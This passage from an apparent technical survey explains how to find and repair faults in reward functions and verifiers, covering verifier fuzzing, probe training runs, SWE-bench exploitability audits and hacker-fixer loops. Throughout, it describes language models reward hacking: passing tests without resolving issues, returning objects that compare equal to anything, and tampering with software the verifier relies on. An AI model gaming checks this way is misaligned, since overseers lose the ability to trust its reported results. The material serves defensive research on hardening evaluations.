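| Code | 100 of 100 | 0.557 | 0 |

The high rates mostly reflect how Ray designed the test. Ray lists eight kinds of change for tool calls. If they were about equally common and the loose verifier missed seven of them, its rate would be 0.875, close to the measured 0.869. In that case, the rate measures how many of the planned changes got past the planted bugs, not how often a real verifier fails. The zeros for tool calls and code are also weak evidence, because those samples contained no correct completions, so a verifier that rejected everything would also have scored zero.

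Ray also added the missing checks one at a time and counted the false positives that remained.

| Type | False positives left after each added check |
|---|---|
| Mathematics (120 wrong) | 100 at the start; 28 with a marked final answer; 28 with a check for contradictions; 0 with a tighter numeric tolerance |
| Tool calls (500 wrong) | 437 at the start; 374 with the tool's name; 187 with argument values; 124 with no extra fields; 62 with no duplicate fields; 0 with nothing around the request |
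| Code (100 wrong) | 55 at the start; 26 with return values instead of printed output; 0 with hidden tests |

This is probably the most useful part of the method for someone repairing a verifier, because it shows which checks matter for a given set of wrong answers. The result depends on the order of the checks, though. The check for contradictions seems useless here, but it might have removed many false positives if it had come before the check for a marked final answer. For code, the checks on the function's name and a time limit came last, when no false positives were left to remove.

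Ray ran some of the completions through three open-source validators to see whether existing software has similar faults. Coverage is the share of completions that a validator could read.

| Validator | Wrong completions accepted | Correct completions rejected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90% |
| A final-answer checker built on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76% |
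| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | none tested | 0% |

All ten false positives from math-verify were partial answers, which gave the correct value in a sentence but not as a marked final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with a stricter rule about format, and someone who only wanted the right number might not call it an error. The jsonschema validator couldn't read any of the bad requests, so its result doesn't show whether it can catch them, though its record would look perfect if the coverage figure were left out.

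The adaptive version of the fuzzer keeps the completions that the loose verifier accepts and the strict one rejects, then varies them further. The share of new variations that exposed a disagreement began at 0.513 for mathematics, 0.888 for tool calls and 0.533 for code. After one adaptive round it was 1.000 for all three. The fuzzer had discarded all other completions, so this mainly shows that the exploits still worked after small changes in wording.

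Ray then ran a template search that received only the verifier's reward. With the loose mathematics verifier, the average reward reached 0.967, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of the final completions. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, it accepted 76%. A very simple form of reinforcement learning produced similar gaps.

In another experiment, the search drew completions from a fixed pool until it found an exploit. It succeeded within two queries in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and within four queries in every trial. When the strict verifiers were used instead, it never found one. The search was fast mainly because exploits were common in the pool. If the draws were independent, a 94% success rate in two draws means about three-quarters of the pool were exploits. A language model at the start of training may produce such answers far less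 often, or not at all.

The study's main limitation is that Ray wrote the planted bugs, the changes that expose them and the strict verifiers that serve as the standard. If Ray overlooked a kind of wrong answer, it would probably be missing from all three. Ray states that the strict verifier is only a stand-in for correctness and that the study doesn't train a language model. The study does show that the procedure needs little computing power, since everything runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, and that comparing two verifiers quickly leads to specific repairs.

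### Showing the designer hypothetical behaviour

Two older methods use a person as the independent check and search for the cases most worth showing to that person. Both come from research on robots and simulated vehicles, where designers can often recognise bad behaviour that they can't write a rule against.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST. It trains a neural network to predict how a person would reward each step, so it tests a learned reward model instead of reward code. First it records random behaviour in the environment and learns a model of which trajectories are realistic. Then it makes up new trajectories by choosing τ to maximise

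J(τ) + λ·log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is under the learned model, λ sets how much realism matters, and J is one of four goals: to find behaviour that has a high predicted reward, has a low predicted reward, makes several copies of the reward model disagree, or is unlike anything seen before. The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats.

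The search for trajectories with high predicted reward is meant to find exploits. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The first examples led up and to the right, so the reward model had learned to reward movement in that direction, even past the goal. The first high-reward trajectories ended in the far corner. After the simulated user labelled these as neutral, later ones ended in the goal region.

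In a test that started agents near the trap, those trained with ReQueST never entered it. Agents trained on labels for real behaviour failed 75% of the time, because they had almost never visited the trap during training. Reddy and colleagues chose this setup to favour imagined behaviour, and when agents started in the same place as in training, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives. Leaving out the search for high reward made no difference to accuracy on the navigation task, so the other three goals could find the same errors.

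Realism is a practical problem for any search that shows its results to people. On the navigation task, ReQueST did best with no realism requirement, because it could then show people places the agent had never reached. In a car-racing game, people found unrealistic trajectories hard to interpret, and the strictest requirement worked best.

These experiments used simulated users. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) later tried ReQueST with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena safely to provide data for the simulator, and 10 more drawing curves that rated the behaviour at each moment. They spent only 2 of those 10 hours on the 200 trajectories that the search had chosen for their high or low predicted reward. Training involved 3 to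 20 times fewer unsafe events than with a standard method, and the agent ate two of the three apples on average. By thinking through the contractors' instructions, the researchers also noticed a bad incentive. The curves rewarded being close to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one without eating it. The researchers fixed this by adding a bonus in ordinary code.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, search over environments instead of trajectories. Their designer writes a reward for a self-driving car as a weighted sum of six features, including speed, lane position and distance from other cars. The method doesn't assume that these weights are what the designer really wants. It assumes only that they produce good driving on the roads the designer has looked at so far:

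P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β · Σ R\*(ξ̃ᵢ))

In this formula, w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote and w\* is the set that would capture the intended task. ξ̃ᵢ is the drive that w̃ produces on road i, R\* is the return of that drive under w\*, and β measures how careful the designer is. Many different values of w\* usually fit what the designer wrote. On an empty road, for example, a car that gives a lot of weight to other vehicles drives just like one that ignores them.

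The method therefore looks for a new road that would most narrow the possible values of w\*. This is usually a road where the remaining candidate values produce different driving. The designer watches how the car drives there under the current reward, changes the weights if necessary, and continues the search.

With simulated designers, this produced better rewards than showing them random roads or the most crowded ones. He and Dragan then tested it with 14 robotics experts from their university, who revised their rewards over four rounds. The experts' final rewards led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as not colliding or leaving the road. On some of the roads that the experts rated most revealing, the car narrowly avoided a crash but broke none of the rules, so a search that used the seven rules as its check would have missed these roads.

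The amount of computation grows quickly because the method has to plan a drive for every candidate set of weights on every candidate road. With 100 of each, every round requires solving 10,000 planning problems. He and Dragan could solve these in batches because their driving simulator was simple, but they say training a policy for each one would be impractical. The method also assumes that some set of weights describes the intended task and that the roads available for the search resemble those the car will drive on later.

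Searching over environments can find faults that a search on a single map would miss. For example, when the key-and-exit code gives a one-time bonus of 0.6, no wrong run on the original grid gets more reward than the correct run, but a search that moves the key far enough away will find one that does.

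## Using a short training run as a test

A probe run is a short training run that a tester makes before the full one to see what behaviour a reward function produces. Even a brief training run is a search for exploits, because reinforcement learning changes a policy much as the evolutionary search changed wrong runs on the key-and-exit task. That search kept any wrong run that earned more reward and varied it further.

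Probe runs visit only states that can occur, because the simulator produces them, and nobody has to imagine the exploit beforehand. Training can also find a long exploit in stages, as long as each stage earns reward. A robot acting at random will hardly ever start an episode by walking straight to the key, then picking it up and dropping it repeatedly. A learning robot can first learn to fetch the key, because the code rewards the pick-up. If it then drops the key and keeps choosing evenly among its six actions, it has a 1 in 5 chance of picking the key up again before it moves away. Each repeat earns reward, so training makes the robot drop the key and pick it up again more often.

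Reading the reward code doesn't show which exploits training will reach. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on how well the reward is specified.

### Comparing reward with success

High reward alone doesn't distinguish an exploit from a good policy. The tester also needs a measure of success that the reward code doesn't compute, which plays the part of the independent check C. It can be too sparse to train on, such as whether the door is open at the end, because it only has to score finished episodes. The procedure is then:

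1. Train a policy from scratch for a fraction of the full budget.
2. Record its average return and the share of episodes that succeed.
3. If reward is high and success is low, replay some episodes to see what earned the reward.
4. Revise the reward code and repeat with a new policy.
5. Start the full run once the success rate is high enough or the rounds run out.

The recordings remain useful after a revision, since CARD's trajectory test, for example, needs real successes and failures to compare.

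Wang and colleagues automated this loop in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, wrote reward functions for nine grid puzzles and four simulated robot tasks. On the puzzles, each probe lasted 500 episodes and the full run lasted 3,000. After a probe, the model received its code, the average reward, the success rate and any automatic warnings, then wrote a new version. The loop allowed up to three revisions and stopped early if the success rate reached 95%.

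Wang and colleagues read the generated functions and found two recurring faults and a third, rarer one. The first is reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the trained agent walked in circles and completed about 5% of episodes. Checking the loop property would have caught this fault without any training, because an agent that walks a circuit of four squares earns 0.08 and ends where it began.

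The second fault is misunderstanding the interface, such as treating the number for "turn left" as a compass direction or reading a field that doesn't exist. This fault disappeared when the prompt described every action and field. The third is weak shaping, where the bonuses are too small to guide the agent.

None of these is a misreading of the task. The set-up made a misreading unlikely, because each generated function took the puzzle's own reward for finishing as an input, and the published examples only add bonuses to it.

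Three rules produced the warnings:

- If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and success was below 0.2, the system warned of reward hacking.
- If both were below 0.1, it warned that the shaping might be too weak.
- If success had stalled after more than 1,000 episodes, it warned of a plateau. With 500-episode probes, this rule never fired.

### Results and controls

In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, the key is in another room off a corridor. The table shows the success rate over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over about ten runs.

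| Reward used for training | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| The same, with 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000 | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| Bonuses written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |
| One generated function | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Best of three generated functions, chosen by probe runs | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised after probes, with the numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
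| Revised with the numbers and a general list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised with the numbers, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The second row shows that the extra training time from the probes doesn't explain the gains. Much of the improvement seems to come from the general list of faults to avoid, which covered rewards at every step, confused action numbers and tiny bonuses. Adding this list to the bare numbers recovered 19 of the 29 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 59 of the 75 on KeyCorridor. The further gain from the warnings was small enough, given how much the runs varied, that it could be due to chance. Anyone can put such a list in the first prompt, before any training.

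A revision that Wang and colleagues print in full supports the same conclusion. The first function for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, and the probe reached 29% success. The model replaced that reward with one for getting further across the grid, which raised success to 67%. The third version reached 78%, and the final one reached 99% in full training. Under the published thresholds, none of the three warnings could have fired at 29%, 67% or 78%, so the model must have worked from its code, the numbers and the list.

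Wang and colleagues then provided the same list and a full description of the interface for the first attempt, and measured how much revision added. They tested Haiku, Anthropic's larger Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on both puzzles. The six average changes ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.7, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

This is weak evidence either for or against revision. The largest gain was Opus 5's on KeyCorridor, from 84.2% to 99.9%, where four runs improved and six did not change. The significance test compares the signs and sizes of the changes, and with only four changes its p-value can't fall below 0.125, so even this gain could not have been statistically significant.

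A simpler search did at least as well with the same budget. It generated two functions, probed both, revised the better one twice without warnings, and chose the best of the four for full training. With Haiku, it averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the diagnostic loop. Neither difference was significant.

The best-supported use of a probe run is therefore to reject bad reward functions. Using probe runs to choose the best of three functions worked much better than taking the first one, and it can be done without having to explain what went wrong. The candidates should include the plain reward for finishing, because on LavaGap, a puzzle about avoiding lava, that reward alone reached 64.4%, while the loop's revised functions reached only 54.4%.

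### False alarms

A low success rate early in training can mean the task is hard. Suppose a reward function gives 0.3 for getting the key and 0.3 for opening the door. An agent that does both but hasn't yet found the goal earns 0.6 with no successes, so the first rule flags reward hacking even though the agent is making progress. When Wang and colleagues switched that rule off, average success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They compared only three runs with the rule and three without, but they take the result as a sign that false alarms had led the model to spoil useful rewards.

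On locomotion tasks, the rule raised a false alarm every time. HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and Hopper, a one-legged robot, earn reward for moving forward and have no success condition. The software recorded success as false in every episode, while the average reward was around 2,000. The model responded to the alarms by removing parts of the reward that worked. On Hopper, the loop's final policy earned 525, compared with 882 from training on the simulator's default reward for the same total number of episodes.

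Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with a check that compared the two halves of the probe and gave a warning if the return fell by more than 10% or changed by less than 5%. This stopped the false alarms but produced no reliable gain. A trend in reward also can't replace a measure of success, because an exploit makes reward rise too. For a running robot, a tester could measure how far it runs before falling.

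### A probe run on the key-and-exit task

Suppose the training run lasts long enough for the robot to find the best policy under each version of the key-and-exit code. The tester could count an episode as a success if the robot reaches the exit, or only if it gets there with the key.

| Code | Learned behaviour | Average return | Reaches the exit | Delivers the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Juggles the key | 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
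| One-time bonus | Walks straight out | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

Either measure exposes the loop, because the juggling robot never leaves. Once the bonus is fixed, only the measure that requires the key reveals the misreading. A tester who counts exits sees 100% success, and Wang and colleagues' procedure would stop there and begin the full run.

Even with the right measure, the first automatic rule stays silent, because a return of 0.5 is not above 0.5. If the programmer had multiplied every reward by ten, the same behaviour would have set it off. A tester who has a reference solution can compare returns with that instead of with a fixed number:

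```python
policy = train(reward, episodes=500)
runs = [play(policy) for _ in range(100)]
paid = mean(total(run) for run in runs)
done = mean(delivered_key(run) for run in runs)
if done < 0.2 and paid >= total(FETCH_AND_EXIT):
    print("earns as much as the intended route without doing the task")
```

The intended route earns 0.2, so this check flags both juggling and walking out. It doesn't flag the agent that had only opened the door, since a complete run would earn more than 0.6. The code scores fresh episodes after training because including early episodes would distort the average. If the robot earns −5.0 per episode wandering for the first half of the training run and 4.6 per episode juggling for the second half, the average is −0.2, which is below 0.2, so the check would miss the juggling.

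A probe that stops too soon can miss the loop. Under the original code, a robot that finds the exit first may learn to walk out, which earns 0.5, and never discover juggling. The tester would then see the misreading but not the bug. Running several probes with different random seeds, or starting some episodes beside the key, makes this less likely.

### Cost

On the grid puzzles, three probes add 1,500 episodes to a full run of 3,000. Longer probes may be worth the time on hard tasks. Final success on KeyCorridor averaged 49% after 300-episode probes, 40% after 500 and 100% after 800, but three runs at each length are too few for these averages to be reliable.

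How often to repeat a probe depends on what causes the results to vary. On DoorKey-8×8, retraining one generated function with ten random seeds gave success rates with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 points for ten different functions trained with one seed, so a single probe of a function was informative. On Hopper, much more of the variation came from sources other than the reward function, including chance during training, so one probe is less informative about the reward.

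Ranking reward functions by early results can also be wrong, because a policy that improves quickly under one reward may level off and fall behind a policy that improves more slowly under another. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) trains several candidates in short slices, scores each policy on a separate task reward and decides after every slice which to continue. Within the same budget, this method found rewards that performed 56% better on average than those from methods like Eureka, and it used as little as an eighth of the computing.

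Some systems train a policy on every candidate reward, despite the computation this takes. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains as many candidates per search as Eureka does, and selects among them using a task measure that the policies are not trained to optimise. On a pen-handling task for two robot hands, the success rate with the best reward rose from 39% after one round to 90% after five.

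For language models, even small experiments take a lot of compute. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used about 9,000 GPU hours for 325 runs on models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, or roughly 28 GPU hours per run.

### Exploits that a short run doesn't reach

A short training run applies little optimisation pressure, and according to *Countdown-Code* (2026), the correlation between a reward and the true objective breaks down as that pressure grows. A run that reveals no exploit therefore shows only that training didn't find one in the time allowed.

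In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known exploits in the reward code and recorded when models began to use them. A language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward code added 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Exploitation began in six of the eight runs, at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. A 60-step test run would have revealed none of the eight planted exploits, and a 100-step run would have revealed two.

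The policy may also lack the skill an exploit requires. One planted feature was a strict layout, which the untrained model produced in 66% of attempts when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other planted features. Once the policy had found that exploit in training, its use spread more slowly. A short run with a small model can miss exploits that are easy for a larger one.

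Early results can look good just before they get worse. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything. The score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the score that training maximised rose to 0.86. A short run that ended at step 100 would have measured the policy near its best and missed the decline.

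A tester also can't choose the length of a short training run from how often the model cheats beforehand. Deng and colleagues found that this rate doesn't determine when exploitation takes over, and that the timing varies even between repeated runs of the same set-up.

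## Confirming a counterexample and repairing the code

A search or a probe run leaves the tester with a suspicion: some behaviour earned a high reward and looks wrong. If the suspicion is mistaken and the tester changes the reward code anyway, the code may stop paying for correct behaviour. A safe order of work is:

1. Reproduce the finding by running the saved input again on a clean copy of the reward code.
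2. Show that the behaviour is wrong by a standard other than the reward.
3. Change the reward code so that it no longer pays for the behaviour.
4. Check that correct behaviour still earns its reward.
5. Keep the input as a regression test, which runs again after every later change.
6. Search again, since the old exploit may have hidden another.

On the key-and-exit task, giving the bonus only once stops the robot from repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. A second search then finds a run in which the robot exits without the key. The first search did not return this run because repeated pickups earned more reward. Adding `and next_state.has_key` to the exit condition lowers the run's total reward from 0.5 to −0.5.

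A third search, this time over different maps, finds a bad incentive. If fetching the key adds more than 24 steps to the trip, the robot again earns more by leaving without it. An exit reward of 5 instead of 1 cures this on every map where the robot can deliver the key within 100 steps. The old exploits stay in the test suite:

```python
def test_old_exploits():
    for run in [JUGGLE, WALK_OUT]:     # total() clears the bonus record first
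        assert total(run) < total(FETCH_AND_EXIT)
```

### Confirming that the behaviour is wrong

For the second step, someone testing a coding task can often compare a suspect solution with the fix that the software's developers made. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used this comparison to audit 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix a problem described in a written report (the issue) and a set of tests is the verifier.

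A language model acting as the attacker was given the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and wrote up to three solutions per task that were meant to pass the tests without resolving the issue. Rajan used a text comparison to remove passing solutions that differed from the developers' fix only in spacing, comments and similar trivia. For the rest, another model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both the solution and the developers' fix. A task counted as exploitable if at least one passing solution gave a different result from the fix.

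| Attacker | Tasks with a passing solution | Tasks with one that behaves differently | Difference on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 49 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 32 of 49 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the developers' fix, average of three runs | 24 of 49 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

With the weaker attacker, 14 tasks seemed exploitable at first, but on three of them every passing solution was the developers' fix. Taking those three out of the count lowered the share of exploitable tasks from 28.6% to 22.4%.

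The stronger attacker raised the rate to 57.8% on the same tests. An exploit rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker, and a weak model's failure to find an exploit is poor evidence that a verifier is sound. Repeating the search also uncovers more exploitable tasks. The three runs with Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28 of them, for a total of 35 distinct tasks.

When Rajan withheld the developers' fix from the attacking model, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were the correct fix, compared with 4% when the model could see the fix it had to avoid. When a fix is small, the shortest code that passes the tests is often correct. The model may also have remembered some fixes from its training data. A solution that passes the tests is therefore not necessarily an exploit, even if its author was trying to cheat. Tightening the tests to reject those 28 solutions would have made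 the tests reject correct code.

A solution that behaves differently from the developers' fix isn't necessarily wrong either, because the fix includes choices that the issue left open. Rajan also read the Sonnet 4 solutions and judged that only 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had accepted a genuine hack. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, deal with this by requiring a witness test for every accusation. A test is a witness against a solution if

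- it checks something that the task description requires,
- the reference solution passes it, and
- the suspect solution fails it.

The first condition protects a solution that words an error message differently from the reference. The second catches tests whose expected results are wrong. One language model writes the tests, and another checks each failure against the task description, without inferring the task's requirements from the reference solution.

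Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks and found witnesses against 34.4% of them. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the figure was 43.5%. Rajan examined 1,344 passing solutions to DeepSWE tasks. Of these, 542 gave a different result from the reference on a stated requirement, two model reviewers both called 47 of them wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of the 1,344. The two audits covered different solutions and models, and Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. Even so, the gap is so large that much of it probably comes from how strictly each audit read the task descriptions. A verifier's error rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states what counted as an error.

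High pass rates can't replace confirming exploits one at a time. Rajan looked at 134 systems submitted to SWE-bench and found that their pass rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap reflects tasks that are easy to pass rather than systems using the loopholes, because it was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all the tasks on which the attacker had passed the tests in any way. Pooling the three attacker runs left some evidence of a modest additional effect from weak tests.

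### Testing the repair by running it

Two faults in Rajan's software show why the first step needs care. The repair program loaded the exploits from a results file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits it tried to block weren't the confirmed ones. A second program, for re-checking the exploits, applied whichever parts of a solution still fitted the code and ran the tests on the incomplete result. Neither fault raised an error. A tester should save the input with the exact version of the code it broke, and make the replay stop if any part fails to load.

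For a coding task, the repair is usually an extra test, which must pass on the correct solution and fail on the exploit. Running it on both takes little effort. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark whose developers did this when they attacked their own verifiers. They added a new check after every successful attack and ran it on the attack and on the reference solutions.

Rajan measured what happens without these runs, using 111 tests that a language model wrote to block known exploits. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the developers' fix, 65 (61.9%) failed, so adding any of these 65 to the verifier would have made it reject a correct solution. The mistakes Rajan traced were ordinary, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

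The remaining tests still might not block the exploits. A model judge read each test and exploit and gave a verdict, and Rajan then ran the tests to check it. Across three versions of the procedure, execution could decide 42 of the judge's claims that a test blocked its exploit, and 16 of those claims (38%) were wrong. In all 16, both the correct fix and the exploit passed the test. In a version that didn't discard the faulty tests first, the judge reported 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

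Eight tasks are too few to estimate how often such repairs succeed, and the attacker, test writer and judge all came from one family of models. Whatever the exact rates, if a test can run, its result should replace a model's prediction of it.

Language models can still write useful repairs if execution filters them. Rajan later studied solutions that had been used to train an open coding model, and obtained a test that met both conditions for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. Models also labeled those fixes as wrong, and no person checked the labels. The labeling is harder to replace with execution because it depends on what the issue meant.

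A confirmed test may also apply to other solutions of the same task. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper audit that examined a few solutions per task in depth and ran the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72% of the faulty solutions that the full audit had found, at 15% of the cost. But the full audit had rejected only about half of the solutions that the cheaper audit rejected. They attribute this mainly to vague task descriptions, because a test based on one debatable reading rejects every solution based on another. A tester should therefore check a confirmed test against the task description, and try it on several correct solutions, before making it a permanent part of the reward.

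### The hacker, the fixer and the solver

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the cycle of attack and repair with three language-model agents.

- The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It can read the verifier's source code and gets up to three attempts per round, with summaries of its earlier failures. If all three attempts fail, the loop stops.
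- The fixer receives the record of a successful attack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. It can also conclude that the hacker solved the task legitimately, in which case the verifier stays as it is.
- The solver receives the original instruction and tries to do the task honestly. If the edited verifier accepts its work, the edit becomes permanent. Otherwise the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

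In outline:

```python
for _ in range(10):
    attack = hacker(task, verifier)        # up to three attempts
    if attack is None:
        break
    candidate = fixer(verifier, attack)
    honest = solver(task)
    if candidate.accepts(honest) and not candidate.accepts(attack):
        verifier = candidate
```

The last condition, that the new verifier must reject the saved attack, follows Rajan's advice to test every repair against the exploit it is meant to fix. Fixers working on different tasks can also share repairs to the software those tasks have in common. One final verifier contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

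Zhong and colleagues tested the loop on KernelBench, where a model writes code for graphics processors and earns more reward the faster its code runs. They collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports and gave them as hints to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash, which ran the loop. With these hints, its attacks succeeded 62% of the time on the original verifier and 0% of the time on the hardened one. The success rate of attacks without hints fell from 76% to 0%.

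Those figures depend on a correction that Zhong and colleagues made after the loop had finished. To save time on KernelBench, they had used a stored reference solution in place of the solver. While blocking exploits, the fixers also blocked a standard function for compiling custom code, which the task instructions demonstrate. The reference solution never calls that function, so it kept passing. Before the correction, the final verifier's zero attack success rate meant little, because it also rejected every honest solution in the test set. The original verifier had accepted 98% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

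The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that the verifier had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let the solution pass. After this change, the verifier again accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions, and all the attacks still failed. The accident shows why the loop needs a solver that produces fresh solutions, because a stored answer tests only the parts of the verifier that it uses.

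Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks, was harder to repair. Zhong and colleagues used a real solver in the loop for this benchmark and tested the loop on 77 tasks, again with attacks and honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Attempts that passed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with documented exploits as hints | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

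Even with a solver, the repaired code rejected some legitimate solutions, because one accepted solution shows only that at least one way of doing the task still passes. On a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a check that compared the program's intermediate calculations with the reference. This check blocked programs that faked a successful result, but it also rejected legitimate ones that used a slightly different formula.

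Some tasks can't be repaired by editing the verifier. For example, one task asks the agent to erase a file securely, but in the test environment the result looks identical to an ordinary deletion. Someone has to change the environment or drop the task.

### Hardening with weaker models

All eight documented Terminal Bench exploits tampered with software that the verifier relied on, which was possible because the verifier ran in the same environment as the agent. An overlapping team, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (October 2026), addressed this in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved each verifier into a separate sandbox and copied over only the files on a list of expected outputs. Then they ran a loop of attack and repair in which the fixer could edit both the verifier and that list.

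The experiment tested whether today's models can prepare verifiers for stronger models. On Terminal Bench, a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, ran the loop, and three stronger models attacked the resulting verifiers. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts by one of the three, Claude Opus 5, on 102 tasks.

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Original | Separate verifier | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
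| Attacks without hints | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Attacks with documented exploits as hints | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Attacks with the verifier's source code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Honest attempts | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

Separation alone stopped most of the documented exploits, without anyone writing a repair for each. It did almost nothing against attackers who could read the source code, because they could look for answers that the verifier wrongly accepts instead of tampering with it. The loop helped more against these attackers, but almost two-thirds of their attacks still succeeded. On KernelBench, the hardened verifiers stopped all of Opus 5's attacks made without access to the source code, but 81% of its attacks with access succeeded.

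The zeros on KernelBench in both studies therefore apply to attackers who couldn't see the verifier. A model in training usually can't see the verifier either, but it receives a reward after each attempt and can learn from that reward. The blind attackers in Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench test received no such feedback.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether searching again after each repair is worth the cost. For comparison, they collected up to 15 successful attacks per task on the separated verifier and made a single repair that addressed them all, with the same safeguards for honest work. Opus 5 with the source code then succeeded in 83.3% of its attacks, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. The full loop cost about $1.45 per task in model fees, and the single repair cost about $0.24. On one task, the hacker got around each of several successive repairs, and one of the weaknesses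 it exploited was still present after the single repair.

Corrupting correct answers can reveal faults that repeated attacks miss. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks, and five of the verifiers accepted clearly wrong outputs. One verifier checked only a table's row count and smallest value, so it accepted a table with missing results. Earlier attacks by a language model had found none of the five faults.

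Zeng and colleagues put every repair through three checks to protect honest solutions. A model reviewed whether the edit changed what the task requires, the new verifier had to accept a stored set of legitimate solutions, and a solver with no access to the reference had to complete the task. Without any of these checks, Opus 5's honest success rate fell to 71.2%.

The separate effects are less clear. Leaving out only the stored solutions lowered honest success to 87.6%, while leaving out only the fresh solver left it at 91.5%, with no visible drop. The fresh solver still helped in one case, a task to build an image classifier. The repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new one, which needed a file that the repair had removed from the list of outputs. The fixer put the file back and kept the new check.

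### Repairs that are too strict

Someone trying to block the juggling on the key-and-exit task could easily create the same problem by withholding all further rewards once the robot has dropped the key.

| Run | Does the task? | No rewards after a drop | One-time bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key, then exit | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drop the key once, pick it up again and deliver it | yes | −0.9 | 0.1 |
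| Juggle until time runs out | no | −4.8 | −4.8 |

Both repairs stop the exploit and leave the reward for the intended route unchanged, so a tester who checks only those two runs can't tell the repairs apart. They give different results in the second row because that run completes the task correctly by a different route that resembles the exploit.

The tester should report the share of correct solutions that the repaired code refuses, next to the share of exploits that it still pays:

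false-negative rate = correct solutions refused / correct solutions tested

The success rate of honest attempts is only a rough guide to how often a verifier rejects correct solutions, because honest attempts can also fail through the solver's own mistakes. On Terminal Bench, 24% of honest attempts failed before Zhong and colleagues hardened the verifiers. If the attempts before and after hardening were equally good, the fall in the success rate from 76% to 65% means the new verifiers rejected about one in seven solutions that the old ones would have accepted.

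A more precise method is to store a set of correct solutions and score it with both the old and the new code. Any change in a verdict is then due to the repair, as long as the verifier gives consistent results. Zhong and colleagues did this for KernelBench, which made the collapse in honest passes clear.

A repaired verifier that is tested on 11 independent correct solutions and accepts them all could still reject up to 24% of correct work, at 95% confidence, by the same formula as for missed faults, (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 solutions, the limit is 3%. A tester should also list undecided cases separately. Rajan recommends counting a repair test that crashes or doesn't run on the correct solution as a failure.

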